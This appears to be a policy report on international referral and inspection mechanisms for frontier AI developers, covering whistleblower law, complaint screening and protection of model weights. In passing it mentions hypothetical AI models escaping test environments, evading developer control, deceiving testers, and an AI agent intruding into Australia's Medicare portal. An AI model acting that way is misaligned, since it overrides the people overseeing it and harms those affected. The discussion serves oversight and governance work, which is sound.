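Good relations do not always prevent complaints, however. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have started more than 600 disputes since 1995, many of them between allies such as the United States and the European Union. Companies and workers who lose money from a trade barrier press their governments to act, and trade disputes are routine enough that they rarely damage an alliance. Governments face less pressure to bring human rights complaints, which mostly concern foreigners who cannot vote in their elections.

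Governments fear that a referral could harm their trade. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. The next month China imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley, and restrictions on other goods followed. China gave other reasons for these measures, but in November its embassy included the call for an inquiry in a list of grievances it gave to Australian journalists. Australia challenged the barley duties at the WTO, and China lifted them in 2023. A government that has lost export markets this way would think carefully before referring a Chinese or American AI developer.

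States can spread this risk by acting together. In September 2018 six countries in the Americas jointly referred the situation in Venezuela to the ICC, the first time member states had referred another member's situation. More than 40 states made referrals over Ukraine in 2022, and 45 signed the questions to Russia about Alexei Navalny's poisoning. A group of countries is harder to punish than a single complainant, although it takes time to form.

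The need to protect secret sources explains less of why states don't use these rights. It may discourage some requests for chemical weapons inspections, but evidence of human rights abuses is often public, and states still left the human rights procedures unused. Protecting sources would matter in some AI cases, such as one that relied on an employee's warning, but much less in the Medicare portal incident, where OpenAI admitted what had happened.

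Some rights of referral probably go unused partly because the remedies are weak. States have brought about 30 cases against each other under the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court issues binding judgments. Most were between hostile neighbours, but in 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained about torture and other abuses by Greece's military government, even though their own citizens were not the main victims. Yet no state has used the right to demand a chemical weapons inspection, even though an inspection is a far stronger remedy than a recommendation.

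States also have easier ways to express disapproval, such as making a speech, supporting a resolution at the Human Rights Council or encouraging an organisation to publish a report. None of these requires them to prove a case, and they can choose how strongly to criticise. A new right of referral has to offer something these methods do not, such as access to evidence or a reply by a deadline.

### Can an unused right still deter?

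A right can deter without anyone using it, as long as potential offenders believe that someone might. The unused right to a chemical weapons inspection gives little evidence about whether such a right deters, but several other cases suggest when the threat of using one does.

Iran suspended uranium enrichment and Qatar agreed to labour reforms while international bodies were still deciding whether to take stronger action against them. In both cases, a complaint was pending and enough members might have voted to act on it. Each government also had something to lose and could avoid losing it by making concessions.

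When Syria refused inspectors further access after their visit in 2008, the IAEA had not requested a special inspection against a government's will since North Korea refused one in 1993. Syria could reasonably doubt that the agency would try again, and the agency did not. States have little reason to fear a procedure they never see used, though one case cannot prove that years of disuse weakened the IAEA's right to request special inspections.

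Using a right of referral regularly for small matters may help keep it from falling into disuse. WTO members often begin with a formal request for talks and settle without a ruling, so starting a dispute does not signal a crisis. The OPCW practises challenge inspections in exercises, which keeps inspectors ready but does not show whether any government would ask for a real one. For AI, a right to ask a developer's host state for facts about an incident might stay in use more easily than a right reserved for emergencies.

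### How people might abuse a right of referral for AI

No right of referral exists specifically for frontier AI yet, so the ways one might be abused can only be inferred from these other fields.

A rival company could abuse a right of referral by complaining just before a competitor released a model, in the hope that an investigation would delay the release or frighten customers. Even an unsuccessful complaint would take up the time of the competitor's engineers and lawyers. But rivals are among the few outsiders who understand the technology well enough to notice a real problem. Hugging Face, for example, is an AI company. A complainant's commercial interest is a reason to check its evidence carefully, but does not show that the evidence is false.

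A government could use a referral to try to obtain technical secrets. American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as US newspapers reported in 1999. Inspectors of a frontier model might learn how the developer trained it or see its weights, which someone could copy and use elsewhere. A government whose own developers had fallen behind might also seek an inspection for the delay it would cause. The United States and China would each have reason to suspect the other of both aims.

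Forged evidence would be a particular problem in complaints about AI agents. Server logs are easier to fake than official letters, and an attacker could make one company's agent look like another's. An international body without access to the developer's records might be unable to expose a forgery or confirm an honest complaint.

Anyone with a capable AI model could also file thousands of complaints with little effort, each with different wording and plausible technical details. Mass filing has already disrupted other procedures. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that almost 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to a US regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their rewards for security reports because poor submissions, many written by AI, were taking up too much time.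 Interpol's review commission built up its backlog with fewer than 3,000 new cases a year, so a small body handling AI complaints could fall behind within days.

Selective use would be harder to recognise than false complaints, because each complaint could be accurate. A government might report every incident at foreign developers and none at its own. If only states could refer concerns, most referrals might come from rivals of the developer's home state. Developers could then dismiss even well-founded referrals as politically motivated, which is one reason to let third parties make referrals too.

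## What protects people who pass on information?

A referral about a frontier AI developer may depend on an employee willing to share evidence from inside the company. Whistleblower laws protect some employees who report to the authorities of their own state or country. The EU's AI Office is the only international body that clearly qualifies to receive protected reports under any of the main laws, and those laws offer little protection to someone who works in the United States.

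A hypothetical engineer in San Francisco tests models for a large American developer. She concludes that an internal model could escape its test environment and carry out a devastating cyberattack. Her managers disagree and continue, and as far as she can tell they are breaking no law. She wants to warn the UN's scientific panel on AI and send it her test results.

### The agreements she has signed

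The engineer will almost certainly have promised to keep company information confidential. Until 2024, some employees also came under pressure to promise never to criticise their employer. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign such a promise when he left, putting nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

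That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Verma and Tiku (2024), in *AI employees warn of technology’s dangers, call for sweeping company changes*, list the letter's four requests to AI companies:

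- not to make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism about risks;
- to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns;
- to support a culture of criticism;
- not to retaliate against people who share confidential information to raise an alarm after other processes have failed.

The letter asked for voluntary promises, so it gave nobody a legal right. Employees have continued to speak out, sometimes losing their jobs as a result. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where Coxon had previously worked, were "gambling with our lives". The New York Times reported later that month that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing.

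Coxon could state a general opinion after resigning, but the engineer wants to keep her job and attach evidence, which is much riskier. If her employer dismisses her, she may struggle to prove why. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination and not for her objections, but she denies the accusation.

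### Whom the laws protect

Five laws, one of them still a bill, matter most to the engineer and her colleagues:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks, even lawful ones, and breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues |
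| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Breaches of the law, including SB 53 | Government and law enforcement agencies, public bodies holding an inquiry, managers, certain colleagues |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law, neglected dangers, security weaknesses | Regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general, Congress, managers, certain colleagues |
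| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and suppliers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Their employer, national authorities, EU institutions and, in some cases, the public |
| US trade-secret immunity | Any individual | Suspected breaches of the law | Federal, state and local officials, and attorneys, in confidence |

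SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, comes closest to the protections requested in the open letter. It lets some employees report a danger that breaks no law, and it prohibits contracts that would stop them. The engineer probably qualifies because her job is to test models for dangerous behaviour. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear how far the protected group extends beyond a company's safety team. The law does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

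The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as help create a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

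The engineer's warning fits the last two of these. A warning that criminals could direct the same model to attack a hospital would be harder to fit, because a human would be in charge. She also has to estimate the damage from something that has never happened. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but LawAI expects the high threshold to deter people from coming forward. An employee who had warned in June 2026 about the agent that later entered Australia's Medicare portal would have faced the same problem, unless they could show that such agents might do far more damage elsewhere.

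If her employer retaliates, the engineer can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law protects her for reporting but does not ensure that anyone acts on the report, because the state attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

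### The federal bill

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover more people than SB 53 and set no minimum number of deaths. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security if the company had failed to respond appropriately. An employee who won a case could get their job back, twice the pay they had lost, and compensation, and no contract could take away their rights under the Act.

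Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out several gaps. An employer could defend itself by citing any response it had made, even a cosmetic one. The bill does not explicitly protect a foreign employee's visa or an employee's equity, which Kokotajlo stood to lose. It also leaves out people at independent organisations that test a developer's models, because the developer doesn't employ them. Gitau and two of the other writers work to protect AI whistleblowers, so they favour broad coverage, but these gaps are visible in the bill's text.

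Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

Congress could also affect SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, would bring state safety laws for frontier AI under federal control, according to the office of one of its sponsors, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A later draft would override only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear how either version would affect California's whistleblower rules.

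### Does an international body count as a recipient?

SB 53 almost certainly does not protect people who pass information to international bodies. According to the text on Counsel Stack, it protects disclosures to the state attorney general, "a federal authority" and certain people inside the company. The law does not define a federal authority, and LawAI doubts that the term includes even members of Congress, so it would be very hard to argue that it covers the United Nations.

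California's general whistleblower law leaves more room to argue that reports to foreign bodies are protected. It covers reports to a "government or law enforcement agency" and information given to a public body conducting an inquiry, and it does not specify that either must be American. The engineer's lawyer could argue that the European Commission qualifies, especially if it is already investigating her employer. But the law protects only reports of lawbreaking, such as a report that the company had misled the public about its safety measures, which SB 53 prohibits.

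The federal bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report corporate fraud, specifies a federal agency, so the absence of the word "federal" from the bill might help someone who reported to the AI Office. However, American courts often interpret general words in a statute as referring only to domestic institutions. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a gun law about people convicted in "any court" applied only to convictions in American courts. The UN's scientific panel would not qualify even on a generous reading, because it does not regulate anything.

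The engineer could send her warning to California's attorney general as well as the UN. Only the report to the attorney general would be protected, so her employer could argue that it dismissed her for writing to the UN. It would be safer to report only to the attorney general or a federal agency and ask them to pass the warning on. Neither would have to do so, and the US government may not want an international body to examine an American company.

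### Trade secrets, export controls and classified information

The engineer's test results may be trade secrets. A 2016 amendment to federal law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) protects people from civil and criminal liability under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to an attorney or a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. People can also use trade secrets in a lawsuit if they file the documents under seal.

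The immunity therefore does not cover the engineer, both because the UN panel is not on the list and because she does not suspect a violation. The law allows her to reach an official "directly or indirectly", which might cover a warning passed on by the UN, but she would be relying on an untested argument that the UN was only an intermediary. Even a disclosure to a federal official would not be covered if it concerned a purely lawful risk.

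Theft of trade secrets can lead to ten years in prison, or 15 if the offender intended or knew that it would benefit a foreign government. A sincere safety warning is very different from typical theft, and prosecutors would have to prove the elements of the crime. But an engineer who sends one to an international body has more reason to worry if every member state can read what the body receives.

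Export controls add another risk. American rules cover certain technical information as well as goods, and showing controlled information to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. Deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison. A memo about managers ignoring a warning would probably contain nothing controlled, but detailed test results about weapons or computer intrusion might. The rules already include exceptions for nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons inspections. An international body for AI would need a similar exception before it could safely invite Americans to send technical evidence.

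Passing on classified information is even more dangerous. Some AI developers do classified work for the US government, and an employee with a security clearance can report concerns about it only to people authorised to receive them, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress. Sending classified material to the UN could be a serious crime, even if the employee's concern was justified. The federal AI bill would not change this, because it protects only lawful disclosures. SB 53 leaves a related gap by excluding catastrophic risks from lawful federal activity. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this exclusion, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada that were lawful but harmed people's health.

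The engineer would be safest if she first showed her evidence to a lawyer with the right clearance, then told the international body only what it needed to question the company. A description of the danger without the test results would expose her less but be easier for the company to dismiss.

### Protection in Europe

Suppose the engineer has a colleague in the developer's Dublin office with the same concern. He is in a much better position, because the EU's Whistleblower Directive now covers breaches of the AI Act and protects people who report to EU institutions as well as to national authorities. He can therefore use the AI Office's reporting tool and have a legal claim if his employer punishes him for it. However, some member states may be slow to apply the new rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

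The directive covers breaches of the law, and the AI Act's explanation of it, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 172* (2024), refers only to "infringements". A severe risk may still qualify, because the colleague could report that the company had failed in its duty to assess and reduce that risk. He would need only reasonable grounds to believe this. His protection would be less certain if the danger came from a model used only inside the company, because it is disputed whether the Act applies to such models.

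A letter to the UN panel would not count as a report under the directive. The directive does protect people who go public in some circumstances, such as when authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. Oddly, the colleague could therefore have more protection if he talks to a newspaper than if he writes confidentially to the UN.

The engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office the same report, but the directive works through the laws and courts of EU countries, which would rarely have power over a dismissal in California.

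### Researchers, campaigners and foreign officials

Outsiders who pass on information risk losing access to the developer's models rather than a job there. The developer can close a researcher's account, claim that the researcher broke its terms of use, or stop working with an organisation that publishes an unwelcome test result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, but SB 53 did not protect them from retaliation.

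Legal demands can put pressure on campaigners. In 2025, as part of its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised it. Encode, a small group that co-sponsored SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to its general counsel at home. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Whatever the reason for a subpoena, a small group that has to search its private messages to comply has less time to pursue a complaint, and its sources may fear that the company will learn their names.

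Governments can punish outsiders too. In September 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on three Palestinian human rights groups for helping the International Criminal Court investigate Israel. The sanctions froze any assets the groups had in the United States and generally prohibited Americans from dealing with them. The United States has not done this to anyone who complained about an AI company, but an organisation with American donors or bank accounts would have to consider the possibility.

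An official who acts for another state has that state's support, and diplomats have immunity from prosecution where they are posted, but an official who acts alone has neither protection. If someone at Services Australia had secretly sent the Medicare portal's server records to the UN, Australian secrecy law would have been a more immediate threat than OpenAI. Australia jailed a former military lawyer, David McBride, in 2024 for giving journalists classified documents about its soldiers' conduct in Afghanistan.

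### How international bodies respond to reprisals

The UN Secretary-General publishes an annual report on reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN on human rights. The 2023 report included allegations concerning at least 220 people and 25 organisations in 40 states. These numbers understate the problem, because some victims ask the UN not to publish their cases and others are too afraid to contact it. The Assistant Secretary-General for Human Rights leads the UN's response, which mostly consists of raising cases with governments, privately or publicly.

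This can embarrass a government, but it may not protect the victim. In September 2013 Chinese police detained the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport as she set off for human rights training in Geneva. UN experts raised her case, but she fell seriously ill in detention and died in March 2014. When campaign groups tried to hold a minute's silence for her at the Human Rights Council, China objected and the Council stopped them.

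The engineer might not qualify for even this limited help. The annual report covers cooperation with the UN "in the field of human rights", which would include a letter to the human rights experts but probably not one to the scientific panel on AI. The report is also designed mainly to cover reprisals by governments, and her employer is a company.

Members of the Aarhus Convention must ensure that nobody is punished, persecuted or harassed for using their rights under it. In 2021 they created the post of special rapporteur to respond quickly when this happens, and the next year they elected Michel Forst, a French human rights expert, to fill it. He can write to governments, make public statements and use diplomatic contacts, and a person can ask for his help before going to court.

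One of Forst's cases concerned Daniel Shaw, a British climate campaigner who had joined an online call to plan a protest on the M25 motorway around London. Forst wrote to the British government and attended the trial. In July 2024 a court sentenced Shaw to four years in prison, and Forst condemned the sentence. The Court of Appeal cut it to three years in March 2025, but its decision rested on British law, so Forst's influence is hard to judge.

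The convention's members can also penalise a government. Belarus harassed activists who opposed a nuclear power plant, including members of Ecohome, an environmental group that had taken the matter to the compliance committee. It then closed the group in 2021. That October the convention's members voted to suspend Belarus's privileges, one of the strongest penalties available to them, unless it reversed the closure. Belarus refused and left the convention in 2022. Ecohome remained closed, and Belarusians lost the right to complain under the convention.

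### Anonymous or confidential?

A source is anonymous if the body does not know who they are, and confidential if the body knows but promises not to tell anyone else. The UN's human rights experts accept only confidential submissions, while the AI Office's tool also accepts anonymous ones.

Anonymity protects a source even if the international body is careless or hackers break into its files. But the body cannot easily tell whether an anonymous source works for the developer. A secure inbox for follow-up questions partly solves this, since the body can ask for details that only an insider would know. Anonymity also prevents the body from intervening if the source's employer punishes them.

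Neither method hides clues in the evidence that could identify the source. If only six people saw the test results, the company may quickly find a suspect. LawAI argues that a company can probably also identify many of the people who use the anonymous internal channels required by SB 53, and that the law does not explicitly forbid it to try. A body can reduce the risk by asking the company a broad set of questions instead of quoting the document it received.

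Confidentiality depends on the officials who handle the information. The UN human rights office has acknowledged that it used to confirm to China whether particular activists planned to attend Human Rights Council sessions. It said it did this only when it saw no danger to them, and that it stopped in 2015. Emma Reilly, an employee who objected to the practice, said it had put activists and their families at risk. The UN dismissed her in 2021, saying she had broken its rules on speaking to the media.

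An international body without police or courts can promise an engineer who passes on information that it will limit who sees her name, warn her before it does anything that might expose her, and protest if her employer or government retaliates, but it cannot promise that she will keep her job or stay out of prison. A UN body can also refuse to give its files to an American court, because a 1946 treaty makes UN documents inviolable and gives the organisation immunity from lawsuits, though the treaty would not stop the developer from searching her work laptop.

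## How can a body screen complaints and protect a developer's secrets?

An international body can reject weak complaints with a few quick tests, but each test also rejects some valid ones. If the body goes on to investigate, it has to treat the developer fairly and protect its secrets. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have detailed rules for this, though the rules suit factories better than files that anyone can copy.

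### Five tests for a complaint

Popular complaint procedures reject most of what they receive. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears individuals' complaints against 46 states, decided 38,573 applications in 2025. It found 31,562 of them (82%) inadmissible or struck them out, according to its *Statistics 2025*. Not all of these were bad complaints, because the court also strikes out cases that the two sides have settled.

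International bodies use different combinations of five tests:

| Test | What it keeps out | Valid warnings it may also keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Complainants must identify themselves | Mass filings under false names | Warnings from employees who fear dismissal |
| Complaints need some evidence | Rumours and guesses | Warnings from outsiders when the developer holds the records |
| Complainants must try national remedies first | Disputes that a local court could settle | Warnings about dangers that are lawful or too urgent for a court |
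| Complaints must meet a deadline | Old disputes whose evidence has gone | Reports of incidents that the developer disclosed late |
| Complaints must not be abusive | Deliberate falsehoods | True warnings from rivals, if the body judges motives instead of evidence |

A body can relax the identity test by letting a lawyer or campaign group file on an employee's behalf. The group would have to check the employee's account and put its own reputation behind the complaint.

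The strictest evidence test is in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions but has not yet taken effect. Under the text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty, a state must base an inspection request on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical information it has gathered lawfully, for example by satellite. A witness's account would not be enough. This is reasonable for nuclear tests because instruments can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away. There is no such signal when an AI model deceives its testers, so the same rule would exclude the account of an employee who saw it happen.

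The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to provide only "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion. A body for AI could ask for whatever someone in the complainant's position should be able to provide. For example, a victim could send server logs, an employee could describe a meeting in detail, and a researcher could send a test that others can repeat.

The usual exception for cases with no effective national remedy would cover many warnings about dangers that break no law, but a victim of an AI agent could still face years of litigation, perhaps in the developer's country. A lighter rule, like the one at the World Bank's Inspection Panel, would only require complainants to notify the developer or a regulator first and wait a few days, unless notice would put evidence or a source at risk.

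The length of a time limit for complaints matters less than the event that starts it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Practical guide on admissibility criteria* describes a four-month limit, which normally starts with the final national decision. If a body for AI had counted four months from the Medicare portal intrusion, Australia's time would have run out on 18 October 2026. OpenAI sent its email 84 days into that period, and the prime minister's office would have had 29 days left when it heard the news. The time limit should start when the victim learns what happened and who was responsible.

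The definition of abuse is not always settled. In *Mouelhi v. Belgium*, the European Court considered what should happen to applicants who distort the facts behind a request for urgent protection, a question that an October 2026 article on the blog Strasbourg Observers describes as new for the court. The question would matter for AI because a complainant might ask a body to delay a model's release before anyone had time to check the facts.

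If the test-ban treaty's council rejects a state's inspection request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the state for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to serve on the council. Similar penalties could discourage false complaints about AI, but they would also deter honest complainants unless the body had to show that the complainant knew the claim was false.

### What fairness to the developer requires

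A developer accused of endangering the public should get notice of the complaint, a chance to reply, an impartial decision with reasons, and a correction if the body clears it. But notice also gives a dishonest developer time to destroy evidence.

The test-ban treaty gives a state accused in an inspection request an early chance to reply. The organisation's head must pass the request on to the state within six hours and ask for an explanation, which the state must provide within 72 hours. The council votes no later than 96 hours after it received the request, so members may have only about a day to read the reply. After an inspection, the state has 48 hours to comment on the draft report, and its comments go into an annex to the final version. A challenge inspection for chemical weapons moves faster, and the accused state has no similar right to reply before the 12-hour period for stopping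 the inspection ends.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors wider access and is in force in more than 140 states, offers a useful compromise. Under the model text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the agency normally has to let a state explain an inconsistency before asking for access. It can ask for access first if waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it can never draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. An AI body could likewise order a developer to preserve its records at once and hear its explanation before making any finding.

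These treaties give only states the right to reply. If Australia complained about American supervision of OpenAI, the US government would reply, and it might know little about the incident or have its own reasons to settle the matter quickly. OpenAI would need a separate right to see the allegations and answer them.

To keep inspections impartial, the Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of the requesting and inspected states from the inspection team. For AI, employment and investments may matter more than nationality, because many people qualified to examine a frontier model have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. A body could require inspectors to declare these interests and could bar anyone from cases involving a former employer or its direct competitors.

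Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the final report goes to every member state, so governments that heard the accusation also learn the result. A company would need more than this, because its customers and investors may have heard the accusation too. If the body publicly names a developer and later clears it, the body should announce that just as publicly and give its reasons.

### Three ways to vote on an inspection

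A body's voting rule can decide whether an inspection happens, even when the evidence and governments' opinions stay the same. Suppose Australia requests an inspection of an American developer, and neither Australia nor the United States sits on the council that decides:

| Rule | What Australia needs | What the United States needs |
|---|---|---|
| The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it (chemical weapons) | 11 members who do not vote to stop it | 31 votes to stop it |
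| The inspection goes ahead only if 30 of 51 members vote for it (nuclear tests) | 30 votes in favour | 22 members who do not vote for it |
| The inspection goes ahead only by consensus | No objections | 1 objection |

The numbers change slightly if both countries sit on the council, because under the two treaties neither may vote on the request. Australia could then get a chemical inspection if just nine members declined to vote against it. For a nuclear test inspection, it would still need 30 votes, now from 49 members, so the United States could block the inspection if 20 of them withheld support. Under a consensus rule, the United States could block the inspection alone if it were allowed to object in its own case.

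Abstentions help the complainant under the chemical rule and the accused under the test-ban rule. This matters because many governments prefer to abstain when a powerful country is involved. The IAEA Board's June 2025 vote on Iran, for example, was 19 to 3, with 11 of its 35 members abstaining. If the test-ban treaty's council split in the same proportions, about 28 members would vote for an inspection, two short of the 30 needed. On the chemical weapons council, only three or four members would vote to stop an inspection, so it would easily go ahead. Under a consensus rule, the three opponents would block it. The comparison is rough, since governments might vote differently if they knew that an abstention would decide the outcome.

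The chemical rule also makes it easier to force an inspection for weak or dishonest reasons. Russia's 2022 proposal to investigate laboratories in Ukraine, for example, would have passed the Security Council under this rule, because only three of the 15 members voted against it.

A body can require different levels of approval for different steps, as the test-ban treaty does. A state can ask another for clarification without any vote and should get an answer within 48 hours. Under the voting rules in the CTBTO text, starting an inspection takes 30 votes, fewer than the 34 that the council needs for most other important decisions. The inspectors report on their progress within 25 days and can then continue unless 26 members vote to stop them, but they need 26 votes in favour to drill for samples.

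A similar approach for AI would let any complainant with a plausible case trigger questions and an order to preserve records. The body could require a vote before taking more intrusive steps, such as testing an unreleased model.

### An illustration of false alarms

Even a good screening process will produce mostly false alarms if real dangers are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a body receives 1,000 complaints and ten of them describe a serious danger. A quick check passes nine of the ten, but also a tenth of the other 990, which is 99 complaints. The body then has 108 complaints to investigate, and only one in 12 is real. If 100 of the original complaints had been real, the same check would have passed 90 real ones and 90 false ones.

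The check still saves a great deal of work. Suppose it takes one day of staff time and a full investigation takes 100. The body could also add a second check, such as asking the developer for documents, which takes five days and makes errors at the same rate but independently of the first:

| | No checks | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full investigations | 1,000 | 108 | 18 |
| Real dangers that reach investigation | 10 | 9 | 8 |
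| Days of staff time | 100,000 | 11,800 | 3,340 |

The second check cuts the work by more than two-thirds but screens out another real danger. That trade-off may be reasonable for complaints about minor intrusions, but not for warnings about a model that could kill thousands of people. A body should therefore let the most serious warnings through on weaker evidence, and allow complainants to return with new evidence after a rejection.

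The illustration also gives a reason to keep complaints confidential at first. If the body published the developer's name after one check, 11 of every 12 announcements would be false alarms. The body might still have to warn people in immediate danger before it finished investigating.

### How inspectors protect secrets

Governments would not have accepted chemical inspections without some protection for commercial and military secrets. Managed access lets the inspected state do more than cover equipment. It also negotiates how much of the site inspectors see, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists other steps it may take, including:

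- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- logging off computers;
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
- letting inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all;
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of the site.

A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' suspicion in another way. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

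The nuclear rules developed from a similar bargain. When the IAEA prepared the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, its Board wanted strict confidentiality rules to go with inspectors' wider access. The protocol allows managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a weapon, as long as inspectors can still check for undeclared nuclear material.

The United States added its own arrangement to protect national security information. It described only some of the measures it intended to use, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a set of documents prepared for the Senate. It might well ask for similar freedom before letting foreign inspectors into an American AI developer.

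### Leaks by inspectors and governments

Managed access limits what inspectors learn, and secrecy rules restrict whom they may tell. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that continue to bind them after they leave. The organisation uses three levels of classification, and staff must check that a recipient has permission before sending confidential material outside the organisation.

These rules failed after the 2018 attack on Douma in Syria. In May 2019 a website published an unofficial engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found there, and people used it to challenge the OPCW's conclusions. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how an inspector kept studying the cylinders against instructions, gave university professors a USB drive containing information classified at the highest level, and exchanged drafts with them through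 a personal Gmail account. Investigators interviewed 29 people and found serious breaches by this inspector and a former colleague, both of whom refused to cooperate. The investigators could not establish who had given the assessment to the website.

The leak also exposed a scientific disagreement. One of the inspectors suggested that there might not have been a chemical attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*. Outside experts reviewed the leaked documents and concluded that they did not undermine the official report. The OPCW pointed out that neither man had seen all the evidence, because most of the analysis took place after their involvement ended.

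Strict secrecy can make such disputes worse if dissenters have no approved way to object. The test-ban treaty allows inspectors' differing observations to appear with the official report. An AI body could copy this rule, since experts will often disagree about what a model's behaviour means. Readers could then compare the minority's reasons with the majority's, and dissenters would have less reason to leak.

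Member governments are another source of leaks. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA circulated a confidential report on Iran to its members, and the Associated Press saw it the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). In a letter to the agency, Iran had stressed confidentiality and objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. A week earlier, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies, as Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports. Even an unproven suspicion like this can give a state an excuse to keep inspectors out.

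In 2025 the agency accused Iran in turn, telling members that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed its highly confidential documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'* reported that Iran called the accusation slanderous. An AI developer or its host government might similarly try to learn what inspectors planned to ask, or who had complained. The body would therefore have to protect its own files as well as the developer's.

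### What would work for AI models

Some managed access techniques would transfer well to AI. Inspectors investigating the Medicare intrusion could supply the addresses of the Australian servers and supervise a search of OpenAI's logs that returned only the matching entries, much like testing a chemical sample only for listed substances. They could also choose days or training runs at random, as chemical inspectors choose buildings. But logging off the computers, another managed access technique, would keep inspectors from seeing most of the evidence.

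A model's weights need the most protection. If someone copies them, the developer cannot recover the copy or find out how many others exist. Whoever holds the copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. A fine or an apology from the international body would not undo this, so its inspectors should never take the weights with them. In most cases they could test the model on the developer's computers and leave with only the results.

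The inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the right model, since a developer could show them a safer version. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, would almost certainly change if the developer altered the weights. But the fingerprint would help only if the developer had recorded it somewhere outside its own control before the complaint.

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so banning storage devices and limiting outgoing data makes them difficult to steal. Training methods are harder to protect in this respect, because an inspector could remember an important one and describe it in a page of notes. Inspectors should therefore see training details only when a complaint depends on them, and should have to wait before taking a job with a competitor.

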